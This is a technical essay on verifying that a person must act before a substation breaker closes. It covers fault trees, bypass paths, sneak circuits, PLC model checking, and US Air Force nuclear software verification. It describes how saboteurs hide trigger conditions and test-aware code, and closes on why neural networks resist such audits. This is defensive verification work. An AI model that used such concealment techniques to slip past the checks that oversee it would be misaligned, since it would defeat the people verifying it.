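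The physical switch makes this arrangement no stronger, because the breaker can close without anyone turning the key if an engineer deletes the condition from the program or a second program writes the 1 into memory. Intruders have altered the programs of industrial controllers at working plants. An owner doesn't need to break in, since changing the program is ordinary maintenance.

Software can also go wrong without tampering or broken parts. Leveson describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced brief spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. These signals were expected, but the software engineers had been told to treat them as evidence of touchdown, so the program shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. At a switching station, a neighbouring cable could similarly induce a voltage on the key switch's wire that registers as a turn of the key.

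Leveson would use simpler hardware instead of software wherever it can do the job. She accepts that good software is possible and cites the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was complex for its time and had an extraordinarily low error rate, but achieving that took very rigorous development. Spray and Cooper similarly say that the operator's console should not depend on circuits or algorithms to catch and block accidental entries, because those can malfunction too.

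The inspector can turn the key to "off", send a close command and watch the breaker stay open. This test shows how the installed program behaved on that occasion, under those conditions. She still has to trust that the program she was shown is the one running, that it has no other condition under which it closes the breaker, and that nobody will change it after she leaves. To find out which kind of switch it is, she needs the back of the panel opened. A switch with two sets of contacts, one carrying the coil's current and the other signalling the knob's position to a screen, is acceptable as long as the first set is in series with the coil.

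### A written procedure

The owner's manual may say that nobody closes the breaker without an operator's approval, while nothing in the equipment holds the breaker open. An inspector who reads the manual, looks at training records and asks staff what they do may find that everybody follows the rule carefully. But the owner can remove the rule simply by deciding to, without using tools or leaving a visible trace on the panel.

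A warning tag on a handle works only if people follow it. The supplier AccuformNMC's *Lockout Tagout FAQs* notes that tags are easier to remove than locks and by themselves protect workers less. People generally respect tags, but a tag has no effect on a program that sends a close command.

Procedures still matter because the stronger methods depend on them. A padlock protects people only after a worker fits it, and a removable link works like ordinary wire if staff leave it in place for convenience. OSHA's lockout rule requires written procedures and training as well as suitable hardware. An inspector who finds a good device should therefore ask what staff must do to keep it effective, and prefer one that resets itself.

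### The five methods at the switching station

| Method | What keeps the breaker from closing or supplying power | What an inspector can see | What she must trust | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | A gap in the conductor | The gap itself | No other route; staff restore the gap | Fitting a motor, or leaving the gap closed |
| Hand-operated contact in series | No current to the coil | Wiring and meter readings | No wire or supply beyond the contact | One short wire, or a motor on the knob |
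| Information held outside | A missing pattern or code | Where staff keep the plug or card | No copy; a sound mechanism | Copying the code into a machine |
| Software-read switch | A condition in a program | The key, and the results of trials | The whole program and every later version | A change to the program |
| Written procedure | Staff obedience | Manuals, records and interviews | The owner's word | A new instruction |

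The station already has a hand switch with real metal contacts, but it does nothing for the owner's claim, because it is in parallel with the other sources. Write *H* for the hand switch, *C* for the control centre, *R* for the relay and *M* for the maintenance session. The coil receives current when

*H* or *C* or *R* or *M*

is true. Making *H* stronger, with a better lock or a secret code, leaves three ways to close the breaker without it. A confirmation prompt on the operator's screen would affect only *C*.

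The disconnector is the best device on the site, but it does not stop the breaker from closing. It also acts too late, because the relay can reclose the breaker long before a technician could reach the crank.

The single change that gives the most assurance is a new hand-operated contact, *K*, between the coil and the last point where the four sources join. The condition becomes

*K* and (*H* or *C* or *R* or *M*).

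The owner should use a two-pole switch and mount it in the breaker's own cabinet, so that little wiring runs between the two. The switch should spring open when released, so that nobody can turn it on and walk away. If a technician were still holding the knob when the relay opened the breaker and reclosed it, one action would close the breaker twice, which the definition forbids. A mechanism that the technician must release and turn again after each closing would prevent this. The circuit that opens the breaker is separate and stays automatic.

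The owner would lose remote closing and automatic reclosing. Exempting the relay would require a wire around *K*, which would be a bypass path.

With *K* in place, none of the scheduling program, the relay or the controller can energise the coil alone, so the inspector no longer has to establish what they might do. She must confirm that all four sources pass through *K*, that nothing else feeds the coil, and that only the coil or a person's hand can release the spring.

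## Reviewing the design: tracing every path to the actuator

To find everything that can close the breaker, an inspector has to start at the spring that closes it and work backwards. Following the signal forwards from the operator's button shows only that the button can close the breaker.

The breaker's mechanical drawing shows two ways to release the spring: the coil, and a lever on the mechanism that a technician can push by hand. Next she lists every wire on the wiring diagram that meets either terminal of the coil, and follows each one from junction to junction until she reaches something that can start a current. One wire leads to an output terminal on the station's controller. The wiring diagram can't show what switches that output on, so she searches the controller's program for every instruction that can, and traces each condition back to an input terminal or a network message. A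 network diagram shows which computers can send the message, and she then has to ask which people and programs use those computers. The US Air Force does similar tracing for nuclear weapon software and calls it critical signal analysis.

The auditor can stop tracing a path only when she reaches a person, or a machine acting without one. If she stops at "The control centre sends a close command", she won't know whether an operator or the scheduling program sent it.

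Diagrams can also mislead her about what depends on what. *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a chapter on American missile launches, borrows a test from the philosopher David Lewis, under which one thing is a necessary cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. Warning data fails this test as a cause of a president's decision to launch, because no procedure binds the president to follow the data, so the chapter draws a dashed arrow between them. The station's flow chart might have an arrow from "operator approves" to "close command sent". The inspector should ask whether the equipment would hold the command back without the approval. If only a rule in the manual requires the approval, the arrow should be dashed, and she can't treat the approval as a condition for closing.

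### The breaker as a fault tree

A fault tree arranges these findings in a diagram. The event under study, here "the breaker closes", goes at the top. Under each event, the analyst draws its immediate causes and joins them with OR if any one is enough, or with AND if all are needed. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in 1962, in a safety study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls, and paired the trees with equations in Boolean algebra, which uses true and false in place of numbers. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, extended the method to a complete Minuteman weapon system to estimate the probability of an inadvertent launch.

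At the station, seven events can release the spring:

- *L*: somebody pushes the lever on the breaker's mechanism.
- *H*: a technician turns the hand switch.
- *O*: an operator at the control centre sends a close message.
- *S*: the scheduling program sends a close message.
- *R*: the protective relay recloses the breaker after a fault.
- *E*: an engineer commands the controller's output through a maintenance session.
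- *A*: a program commands the output through a maintenance session.

Any one of them is enough, so

breaker closes = *L* or *H* or *O* or *S* or *R* or *E* or *A*.

The spring also has to be charged and the station's battery has to work, but the expression leaves these conditions out. Boeing's analysts had a similar ground rule. If a fault could get through only when something else worked normally, they assumed it was working. Without that rule, an owner could count the chance of a flat battery as a safeguard.

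A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the top event. Here each of the seven events is a minimal cut set by itself. {*L*}, {*H*}, {*O*} and {*E*} each contain a human event, but {*S*}, {*R*} and {*A*} do not, so they are bypass paths.

Reducing every combination to its minimal form removes human steps that the combination doesn't need. For example, {*O*, *S*}, in which the operator and the program both send the message, also closes the breaker, but *S* alone would have been enough.

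Necessity holds in the model only if every minimal cut set contains a human event. If one of them doesn't, the events in it can close the breaker with nobody acting. If they all do, any combination that closes the breaker must include a person, because it must include at least one of these sets. The inspector can check this quickly by setting every human event to false and simplifying the expression. Here that leaves

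*S* or *R* or *A*,

so the owner's claim fails.

### The new contact and the old disconnector

Now suppose the owner fits the hand-operated contact *K* in series with the coil. The lever still works without it, because it acts on the spring directly. The expression becomes

breaker closes = *L* or [*K* and (*H* or *O* or *S* or *R* or *E* or *A*)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives seven minimal cut sets again, but each now contains *L* or *K*, so the whole expression is false when both are false. So in this model, the breaker can't close unless a person acts.

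The disconnector appears in neither expression, because it affects a different event, the arrival of grid power at the data centre. Write *D* for a technician cranking the disconnector closed. While its blades are open,

power arrives = *D* and (breaker closes).

Every minimal cut set then contains *D*, so even without *K* the power can't arrive unless a person acts. But once the disconnector is closed, the analyst replaces *D* with "true". Since "true and *X*" is just *X*, *D* drops out of every cut set and the three bypass paths come back.

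| What starts the closing | Breaker closes, without *K* | Breaker closes, with *K* | Power arrives, disconnector open, without *K* | Power arrives, disconnector already closed, without *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | {*L*} | {*L*} | {*D*, *L*} | {*L*} |
| Hand switch | {*H*} | {*K*, *H*} | {*D*, *H*} | {*H*} |
| Operator's message | {*O*} | {*K*, *O*} | {*D*, *O*} | {*O*} |
| Scheduling program | {*S*} bypass | {*K*, *S*} | {*D*, *S*} | {*S*} bypass |
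| Relay | {*R*} bypass | {*K*, *R*} | {*D*, *R*} | {*R*} bypass |
| Engineer's session | {*E*} | {*K*, *E*} | {*D*, *E*} | {*E*} |
| Program in a session | {*A*} bypass | {*K*, *A*} | {*D*, *A*} | {*A*} bypass |

The same substitution corrects a more tempting mistake. Somebody enabled automatic reclosing in the relay's settings, and if the owner's analyst draws that as an event, the relay's cut set seems to include a human action. But the act is years old and was not meant to cause this closing, so the event is also set to "true" and drops out of the cut set.

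A fault tree of this kind does not represent timing, so {*K*, *S*} is the same set whether the technician turns the knob while the program is sending its message or turned it the day before. The analysis relies on the knob springing open when released, which the reviewer has to confirm separately. The tree also cannot show whether one turn of the knob could allow two closings.

### Broken parts and added wires

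So far every part has worked. Let *W₁* and *W₂* be the events in which each of *K*'s two poles conducts although nobody is turning the knob, either because its contacts have welded or because somebody has fitted a wire across them. In the expression, *K* becomes

*K* or (*W₁* and *W₂*),

and three new minimal cut sets appear with no human event: {*W₁*, *W₂*, *S*}, {*W₁*, *W₂*, *R*} and {*W₁*, *W₂*, *A*}. A worn latch might also slip and release the spring by itself, which is a cut set of one.

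Strictly, then, necessity fails for any machine whose parts can break. The inspector can still say that it holds while the parts work as designed, then list the exceptions and how many things must go wrong in each. If each pole had a 1 in 1,000 chance of welding shut between inspections, and the two failures were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. Such figures depend heavily on how long a fault goes unnoticed. Under Boeing's plan, a failure that normal maintenance would detect and repair counted as lasting 48 hours, and one that nobody monitored counted as lasting the whole maintenance period. A welded pole on *K* changes nothing that staff would notice, so it belongs in the longer category unless somebody tests each pole separately.

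Boeing also assumed that failures happen at random. That is reasonable for welded contacts, but an owner who wants to get rid of the technician can fit both wires in an afternoon, and the one-in-a-million figure then no longer applies. The two poles also aren't fully independent, even in an accident, because they share a housing and a single test plug left across the switch could bridge both. For deliberate bypasses, it is more useful to ask how long the work would take and what trace it would leave.

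### Inadvertent-launch analysis

The American military still uses fault trees to answer a version of this question. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes an inadvertent-launch analysis, which examines how a nuclear weapon could be launched or released by accident. Analysts usually base it on a fault tree or a probabilistic risk assessment, and they may or may not quantify the results. They look for human actions, component failures and combinations of the two that could defeat the design's safeguards. The analysis covers every subsystem, including launch platforms and support equipment, and the military updates it as the weapon changes.

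A technician who turns *K* by mistake has still acted, so necessity holds at the station. An inadvertent-launch analysis would count the same mistake as a cause. The military's question is therefore broader than the inspector's, and a full analysis of it would contain the cut sets she wants, with human errors among them.

The manual covers malicious acts in a companion method, the unauthorised-launch analysis, and this separation suits the station too. Both analyses can use the same tree, but for malicious acts the reviewer has to assume that anyone who wants to fit a wire or copy a password will do so.

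For both analyses, the manual states that the chance of a launch may never be completely eliminated. An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), put this more explicitly. Its safety standards required measures to "prevent" inadvertent launch, and it defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility, without absolute assurance. The owner of the switching station says "cannot", a stronger word than the military used for its missiles. The current policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024), also requires measures against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means".

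### Sneak circuits

Boeing's fault trees started from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated" and showed what could then go wrong. But the design itself can contain a route to the actuator that its designers never noticed. If the analyst draws the tree from the designers' account of how the circuit works, the tree will omit that route.

Engineers call such a route a sneak circuit, and it can cause trouble even when no component has failed. NASA became worried about sneak circuits during the Apollo programme and in early 1968 set up a team to look for them in the spacecraft. Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970), written from that work, defines a sneak circuit as a hidden electrical condition that causes an unwanted function or blocks a wanted one.

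In NASA's original example, a rocket was connected to its launch pad by a tail plug and a fly-away umbilical cable, which both pulled out as it rose. When the tail plug came out first, current flowed backwards through the coil that switched the engine off, and the engine stopped just after liftoff. The coil, the plug and the cable had all worked, but the designers had not considered how the circuit would behave in the short interval when only one connection remained.

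Boeing divided sneak conditions into four kinds, and all of them could occur at the station:

- A sneak path carries current along an unexpected route, perhaps into the coil from a neighbouring circuit.
- Sneak timing makes something happen at an unexpected moment. The scheduling program might leave its close command switched on, so that a technician who turns *K* just to test it closes the breaker.
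- A sneak indication is a false or ambiguous display, such as a screen that shows the breaker as open when it is closed.
- A sneak label leads a person to operate the wrong control. If the plate beside *K* read "lamp test", people would close the breaker without meaning to.

Only a sneak path could make the technician unnecessary. With the other three, someone may still turn the knob, but without knowing what it will do, so they haven't really made the decision.

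To find sneak circuits, analysts redraw the wiring as simple trees, with the power supply at the top, the ground at the bottom, and only the switches and loads that matter. They begin with every switch closed in every position, so that all possible routes appear, and then open those that can't be closed together. Each junction belongs to one of a few standard patterns. The worst is shaped like an H, with two lines from power to ground and a branch joining them. Current can flow either way along that branch, depending on which switches are closed. According to NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995), the H pattern accounts for almost half of all critical sneak circuits, and analysts have more than 60 questions to ask about each one.

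The Apollo work uncovered more than 60 sneak circuits in its first two years. Changing the crew's procedures was enough to prevent most of them. That was a sensible remedy for a spacecraft, but it would not help the station's owner, because a bypass path would still exist even if staff promised to avoid it.

NASA warns that the work is expensive and needs specialised training, and recommends it only where the potential hazard is high. Cost matters less at the station, where the circuit around one coil might fit on a single sheet. Gregory (2017), in *Sneak Path Analysis*, regrets that safety engineers have not widely adopted a version of the method. Rankin and Williams, in *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems*, thought the technique particularly suitable for industrial controls. The European space standard ECSS (1997) extends the idea beyond wiring to unexpected flows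 of mass, energy, data or logic, so a reviewer could apply it to the breaker's spring or the controller's program.

### Proving a property of the controller's program

If the owner fits *K*, the claim no longer depends on the controller's program. But the owner may prefer a key switch that the controller reads, or want to keep automatic reclosing as an exception. The claim then depends on the program, and the reviewer needs to know what it will do in every situation.

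A PLC runs its program in a loop. It copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program once on that frozen copy, writes the results to its outputs, attends to communications and starts again. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-PLC+*, put a typical cycle at between 1 and 100 milliseconds. This regularity makes it possible to state a requirement as a formula about every cycle:

G(close → hand_contact).

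G stands for "globally" and means "in every cycle". The arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". The formula therefore means that whenever the program commands the breaker to close, the hand contact is on. It allows the contact to be on without a command to close.

A model checker is software that checks the formula against the program for every possible sequence of inputs. At the start of each cycle, every input can take any value, even if the combination seems implausible. The checker either proves that the formula always holds or produces a counterexample, a list of inputs that breaks it.

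Suppose the program has two rules. If the hand contact is on, it sets a variable called *permit* to true. If *permit* is true and a close request arrives, it switches the close output on. The model checker finds a counterexample two cycles long:

| Cycle | Hand contact | Close request | *permit* | Close output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | none | true | off |
| 2 | off | arrives | true | on |

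The program kept *permit* true after the technician turned the knob and let go. The programmer may only have wanted to spare him from holding it. A test begun just after a controller reset would have missed the problem, because *permit* would have been false. If the programmer removes *permit* and makes the close output depend directly on the contact and the request, the formula holds.

Some checkers examine only a fixed number of cycles. A thousand 10-millisecond cycles cover ten seconds of operation. To cover all future cycles, Dantas and colleagues use k-induction. The checker proves that nothing goes wrong in the first *k* cycles, and that any *k* good cycles in a row must be followed by another good one. Together, these proofs rule out a violation at any time.

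The formula is weaker than the owner's claim, since the program could close the breaker twice while the technician holds the knob. The reviewer would add a second requirement, that after one close command ends there is no other until the contact has been off. For the reclosing exception, she could use

G(close → (hand_contact or recent_fault_trip)),

where recent_fault_trip is true for two seconds after the relay has opened the breaker because of a fault, and becomes false as soon as the breaker has reclosed once. She would then have to check how the program calculates it.

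### The size of program that tools can check

Timers used to be a serious obstacle. In the programs that Dantas and colleagues tested, a timer could hold any of 32,768 values, so eight timers together had about 10³⁶ combinations. They compared their prototype with nuXmv, an established model checker, on four programs in ladder diagram, a graphical language whose lines are called rungs. The prototype proved the largest program, a traffic-light controller with 21 rungs and eight timers, safe in 0.19 seconds, while nuXmv had not finished after two minutes. On two programs with two timers each, nuXmv took about a minute and a half or more, and the prototype took less than 0.2 seconds. On the smallest program, which had four rungs and no timers, the tools were about equally fast. The prototype's speed is impressive, but Dantas and colleagues were testing their own tool on programs they had selected,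 and 21 rungs is small for an industrial controller.

*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the verification of a complete program for a real plant. The program controls access to a particle accelerator at GSI, a German research centre, and keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam. It has too many possible configurations for GSI to have tested them all. Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, checked it against GSI's formal requirements, and the developers corrected the discrepancies the engineers found. The developers were a separate team at CERN, so the checkers were independent of them but worked for the same institution. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe that no organisation had previously trusted another to verify a whole safety-critical PLC project. They don't claim that the program is free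 of errors, because the verification software may itself have bugs.

Railways have gone further. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a signalling system developed with a formal method called B now runs on more than 100 metro lines. *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes a railway problem similar to the station's, in which engineers must prove that a signal shows "proceed" only when it is safe. They write the condition once for all railways, add a description of the particular track, and combine both with a model of the actual control system. An owner with hundreds of breakers could do the same, but a mistake in one station's description would undermine the proof for that station.

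Such tools can probably handle a small controller that supervises one breaker. The protective relay is harder because it runs its manufacturer's own software, which the inspector may not be able to read. The CERN team had a milder form of this problem with ready-made functions from Siemens, which keeps their workings hidden. They simulated each function, wrote their own version (about 100 lines of code for one of them), and proved that it matched the original in every scenario they had simulated. This is reasonable for a component that isn't designed to deceive, but it would miss a function that behaves differently under a condition nobody thought to simulate.

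A proof can also succeed because the model is missing something. An earlier version of Dantas and colleagues' tool ignored timers in some diagrams, so in its model of one traffic-light program the orange light never came on. Every safety requirement about the lights then held because nothing ever happened, which they call vacuous verification. At the station, if the model left out the block that produces the close command, "close" would always be false, and G(close → hand_contact) would be true even if the real program didn't require the hand contact. The reviewer should therefore also use the checker to look for a sequence in which the breaker closes, because the proof is worthless if there isn't one. The newer tool handles the standard timers, but for some manufacturers' blocks it still issues a warning and substitutes an arbitrary value. Dantas and colleagues accept that this can produce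 a false verdict of "safe".

Even a sound proof covers only the program. In the formula, "hand_contact" refers to a location in the controller's memory, which can hold the same value whether someone turned a knob or a stray voltage reached the input wire.

### Whether the list of paths is complete

A cut set can contain only events that somebody thought to include. If the reviewer forgets a command path, the tree shows one fewer bypass and the design looks better than it is. This is the most serious objection to the approach, and no calculation on the tree can reveal the missing path.

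A good design can reduce how much the reviewer has to know, however. Let *U* stand for everything that can send a current towards *K*, including sources she has never heard of. Let *V* stand for everything that can release the spring without going through *K*, leaving aside the lever. Then

breaker closes = *L* or (*K* and *U*) or *V*.

Every cut set that comes from *U* includes *K*, whatever else *U* contains, so the claim still holds if the reviewer missed a scheduling program or a password. Only *V* has to be complete, and most of *V* is inside the breaker's cabinet. Without *K*, the reviewer would need a list of every computer and program that could ever reach the controller, which she is unlikely to get for a networked station.

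Test and maintenance equipment is easy to leave out of *V* because it is absent on most days. Boeing's Minuteman plan gave checkout equipment and maintenance equipment their own fault trees, and also covered any unsafe effects each could leave behind after the work was over. A technician's test set at the station might feed the coil directly, on the far side of *K*, and a forgotten test lead might stay there for years.

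Reviewers can also miss paths created by shared power supplies. The Apollo analysts noticed that sneak circuits often appeared where an unusual combination of switches joined two supplies. In the breaker's cabinet, a motor recharges the spring after each closing. It has to run without anyone holding the knob, so its supply can't pass through *K*. Live wires of both polarities therefore end a short distance from the coil's terminals, and two misplaced connections would energise the coil. The wiring diagram may show the motor and the coil on different pages, so a reviewer who traces only the coil's circuit wouldn't see them together. A partition between the two sets of terminals would help prevent the misplaced connections.

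Manufacturers sometimes keep a remote connection to equipment they support. If it reaches the controller, it belongs to *U*, and *K* takes care of it. If the owner relies on software instead, the connection is a possible bypass path, and the reviewer has to find it. The network diagrams that American owners keep for NERC CIP are a place to start, but they won't show a modem that a contractor installed without telling anyone.

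All of this assumes that the drawings are right. The Apollo team found many errors in the schematics while tracing the circuits, even though the programme kept unusually careful records. NASA's guideline therefore requires data that represents the circuitry as built. A second reviewer who draws a tree from the same documents may catch the first one's oversights, but won't find a wire that the documents omit, whether through carelessness or because the owner deliberately left it out. Somebody has to open the cabinet and compare the wiring with the drawing to find it.

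## How the US Air Force verifies human intent in nuclear weapon software

A proof about the controller's program assumes that the reviewer has the program that will actually run, and it is easier to trust if nobody who wrote the program was trying to deceive her. The US Air Force has rules for software where it won't assume either. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a 60-page manual numbered DAFMAN 91-119, covers software that handles commands to prearm, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. Its definition of software includes configuration files and ladder logic, so the same approach would cover a PLC's settings as well as its program. The manual sets out what developers and verifiers must do, but gives no figures for how often verifiers have caught anything.

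The Air Force last changed the manual in August 2022. More than 80 specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite it. In *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, Segura expected the new edition later that year. In July 2026, the Air Force's publications site still had the 2022 text. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) revised the general standards the manual is based on, but left existing rules in force until they are replaced.

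### Critical signals and human intent

The manual calls a function critical if it readies a nuclear weapon for use. A critical signal is an action or a transfer of information that deliberately helps to switch such a function on, or to switch it off for safety. Examples include entering the code that authorises a weapon's use, prearming (a reversible consent at the start of a mission), and the commands to arm, launch and release.

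The manual defines "human intent" as "the action of an authorized human to engage the critical function", which is close to what an inspector of the switching station would call the human step. An officer who presses the right button without understanding the situation still meets this definition. Some of the manual's other rules would help that officer, since the software must report faults and incorrect entries, and an aircraft's screen may label a button only when the button can do something. But none of these rules gives the officer the time or the freedom to refuse, so software that passes every check in the manual could still be part of a system in which nobody makes a real decision.

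The command that makes a weapon safe is also a critical signal, but an automatic system may send it. The manual treats human intent as implicit in this case. The station's owner makes the same distinction by requiring a person to close the breaker but letting the relay open it.

The program office, which manages the weapon system for the Air Force, must produce a critical signal analysis that contains:

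- the flow of each critical signal from human intent to the activation of the critical function;
- every component between the two;
- the effect that each component could have on the signal;
- the mechanisms that protect the signal.

Suppose the station's owner rejects the hand-operated contact *K* and relies on a key switch that the controller reads. The analyst would trace the path from the key through the input terminal, the controller's program and the output terminal to the coil. She would note that a stray voltage at the input terminal could imitate a turn of the key, and that the program could command the output with the key off.

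This analysis traces forwards from the person, so it would reveal the scheduling program only if the analyst asked what else can make the controller close the breaker. A civil inspector should therefore also trace backwards from the breaker's spring.

The manual limits the work to components that interpret a signal or could alter it harmfully in a way the receiver would not detect. A converter that passes on an encrypted command is excluded because it can neither read the command nor change it undetected. By the same reasoning, an inspector at the station would not need to examine every network device between the control centre and the controller, provided that the encryption is sound and old messages cannot be reused.

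### Rules for the human action

The manual recommends that designers avoid systems that go ahead unless a person intervenes, such as one that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. This rule is weaker than the manual's binding requirements because it uses "should" instead of "shall" and lacks the code that identifies who may waive a requirement.

Before the software sends the final irreversible signal to launch or release, it must receive two distinct human affirmations, and the operator must be unable to give either by accident. The manual doesn't require the affirmations to come from two people. The rule against launch by a single operator comes from the Department of the Air Force's separate criteria for the whole weapon system.

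Withdrawing consent must be easier than giving it. A single action must be enough to withdraw it at any point until launch or release, and the software must then cancel the signals it has already sent and return to its earlier state. An unrecoverable failure has the same effect as a withdrawal. If the station followed these rules, a fault in the circuit that reads the key would count as "off", and a technician who had given two confirmations could cancel both with one button.

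Several rules protect the prearm signal, the pattern that an accident is unlikely to produce. The source code and configuration files may not contain it in a directly usable form, and the software may assemble it only as a result of an operator's action. After sending the pattern, the software must overwrite every memory location that held it. The software may not try to repair a damaged pattern, apart from standard error correction, because a repair could turn a wrong input into a correct signal. The words "directly usable" could allow a scrambled copy, which is less strict than Spray and Cooper's advice to keep the pattern out of the machine entirely.

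The manual also regulates how software represents a command in memory. The station's controller records a turn of the key as a single 1, so one faulty bit could turn "off" into "on". The Department of the Air Force requires longer patterns that differ in many positions, so that no error in two bits can turn one valid value into another. As a short example, if 10110010 meant "closing permitted" and 01101010 meant "closing forbidden", four particular bits would have to change to turn one into the other. The software could reject any other pattern as an error. This takes very little effort, and it would protect against electrical noise, though not against a program that deliberately writes the right pattern.

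Finally, the routine that sends a critical signal must itself check that all the conditions for sending it are met, and must do nothing else. A verifier can then examine a short piece of code closely, and a mistake elsewhere in the program is less likely to send the signal by calling the routine at the wrong time.

### When the software may send the final signal itself

One clause seems to weaken the rule about two affirmations. It allows the software to send the final signal automatically if a person has already met the requirements for human intent earlier in the sequence, for instance by prearming the weapon and authorising its use. An authorisation the crew entered before the mission began doesn't count towards the two, so in that case the two actions have to be prearming and then launch or release.

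This is defensible for a bomb. The crew has chosen to use the weapon, a computer may time the release better than a person, and the crew can withdraw consent until that instant. But the clause sets no limit on the time between the last human action and the automatic signal, so *T*, the greatest age at which an act still counts in the breaker example, has no stated value. The crew also has only a veto until release, because the system will release the weapon unless somebody withdraws consent. This is still better than the automatic prearming that the manual discourages, since somebody must consent before the sequence can start.

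The clause would be riskier at the station, where a program might use one pair of confirmations to permit every later closing. The rule that software must erase authorisation codes after sending them makes this less likely, but an owner adopting the clause should still limit each pair to one closing within *T*. With a short *T*, the clause would let a technician approve a closing and let the controller time it exactly, which is useful when two supplies must be synchronised before they connect.

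### Three levels of verification

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons branch decides how thorough the checks on a piece of software must be. It can require regression testing, a Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) or a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA).

| | Regression testing | NSATE | NSCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Has a change elsewhere disturbed the critical signals? | Does the software meet the safety requirements? | Does it meet them and do nothing else, even if somebody tried to sabotage it? |
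| Who does it | Usually the developer | An independent organisation | An independent organisation |
| Requirements and procedures | The developer's | May include the developer's | The verifier's own, aimed at sabotage and unintended actions |
| Tools | Shared with the developer | Assembled independently | Assembled independently |
| Protection of the check | Ordinary industry security | Ordinary industry security | Special measures against sabotage, and change records that nobody can forge or disown |

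Software that can start, alter or validate a critical signal should undergo NSCCA. So should any software that shares memory with it, because a fault in that software could overwrite the critical program's data. NSATE covers less sensitive software, such as some navigation programs and the software in equipment that tests weapon components. Regression testing is for changes that don't modify the critical code and that the safety branch thinks are unlikely to affect it.

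At the station, the program that commands the close output would need NSCCA. The software in a technician's test set might need NSATE, and a new screen layout in the control centre might need only regression testing. If the developer moved the controller's program to a different processor or rebuilt it with a changed compiler (the software that translates source code into processor instructions), the program would need NSCCA again, and the verifiers would concentrate on the effects of that change.

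NSCCA is the level that comes closest to testing whether a human action is necessary. The verifiers must show that the system performs only authorised functions, only when authorised, "and nothing else". Verifiers doing an NSATE don't have to assume malice, so they could pass a controller that always closes the breaker correctly when a technician turns the key, even if a hidden instruction would also close it on some future date. In an NSCCA, the verifiers must look for such an instruction.

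### Keeping the verifier independent

The rules on independence are much the same for NSATE and NSCCA. The verifier must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developer. The two may not belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, their chains of command may not meet below the head of a major command or an agency. The developer must wait three years, or the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer, before engaging a former verifier on the same program. Without this delay, an engineer might go easy on a firm she hoped to join soon, or take the verifier's methods with her. The manual sets no similar waiting period for engineers who move from developer to verifier and might then check their own work, although the general independence requirement could cover them.

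Verifiers sign non-disclosure agreements and are not allowed to tell the developer how they test. Their defect reports should not reveal which procedure found the defect. This is because a dishonest programmer who knew the tests could write code that behaved well only during testing. The secrecy also gives an honest developer less help in understanding what went wrong, so fixing it may take longer.

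The manual also restricts where the verifier's tools come from. The developer should supply only what the verifier needs to reproduce the development environment, and the verifier should get everything else from the original suppliers. The verifier then rebuilds the program from the source code and compares the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered. If the two are identical, the verifier knows that the delivered program was built from the source code it has read. If they differ, the developer may have used another version of the compiler, or somebody may have added something that isn't in the source code.

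A match between the verifier's and developer's compiled copies doesn't show that the source code is safe. The copies could also match if the compiler were corrupted, because the verifier and developer should use the same compiler, and it would put the same malicious instructions into both. The manual therefore requires developers to buy such tools without the seller learning that they are for a nuclear weapon. A seller who wanted to sabotage the weapon would then have to corrupt the product for every customer, which increases the risk that one of them would notice. The owner of a breaker could buy a general-purpose compiler this way fairly easily, but not a PLC manufacturer's own programming software, whose customers all run industrial equipment.

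The Department of the Air Force allows program offices to put only certified software into service, and suggests another bit-for-bit comparison to confirm that the operational version matches the certified one. This goes further than its hardware certification, which covers only the design.

### Unused code and fixed execution

The software may not contain unused code, meaning instructions it never needs. A saboteur could hide a routine there that runs only on a rare message or date. The manual's preferred way to find unused code is statement coverage testing, in which a tool records every statement that runs during the tests. If a program has 2,000 statements and the tests have run 1,990, somebody has to explain the other ten. Some will handle faults that are hard to produce on demand, and the developer may keep those if it documents them. A verifier looking for sabotage should read the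 statements that are kept with particular care.

The Department of the Air Force calls this test conclusive proof that software has no unused code, but it can't exclude a hidden condition inside a statement that does run. Consider this line in the controller's program:

close = request and (contact or counter = 48213)

The controller executes the line in every cycle, so the tool counts it as used. But if a request arrived when the counter reached 48,213, the breaker could close without anyone touching the contact. Someone reading the source code would probably spot this, and a model checker would find it if its model included the counter. The coverage test is useful because it leaves the reader less code to examine, and all of that code has a known purpose.

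The manual also requires the program to occupy the same places in memory on every run, and forbids it to change its own instructions or compile parts of itself while running. Software that has to cancel a critical signal or make the weapon safe must also avoid random choices and anything else that could make the order of execution unpredictable. Without these rules, the program could behave differently in the weapon than it did when the verifier examined it. The bit-for-bit comparison also needs reproducible compilation, because if two honest builds differed in thousands of places, one malicious difference would be very hard to see.

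These requirements would be difficult for a machine-learning component to meet. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Under the manual, source code should be "intelligible and easily audited", even when another program generated it, and nobody can read a list of weights that way. The requirement for fixed execution might not exclude a network with frozen weights, since it can give the same output for the same input every time. Coverage testing would reveal little, because an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights in every calculation. Comparing the delivered weights with a stored copy would show only that nobody had replaced them. Rebuilding them from the training data would require reproducing every random choice and the exact order of the arithmetic. A network that kept learning in service would soon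 differ from the certified version.

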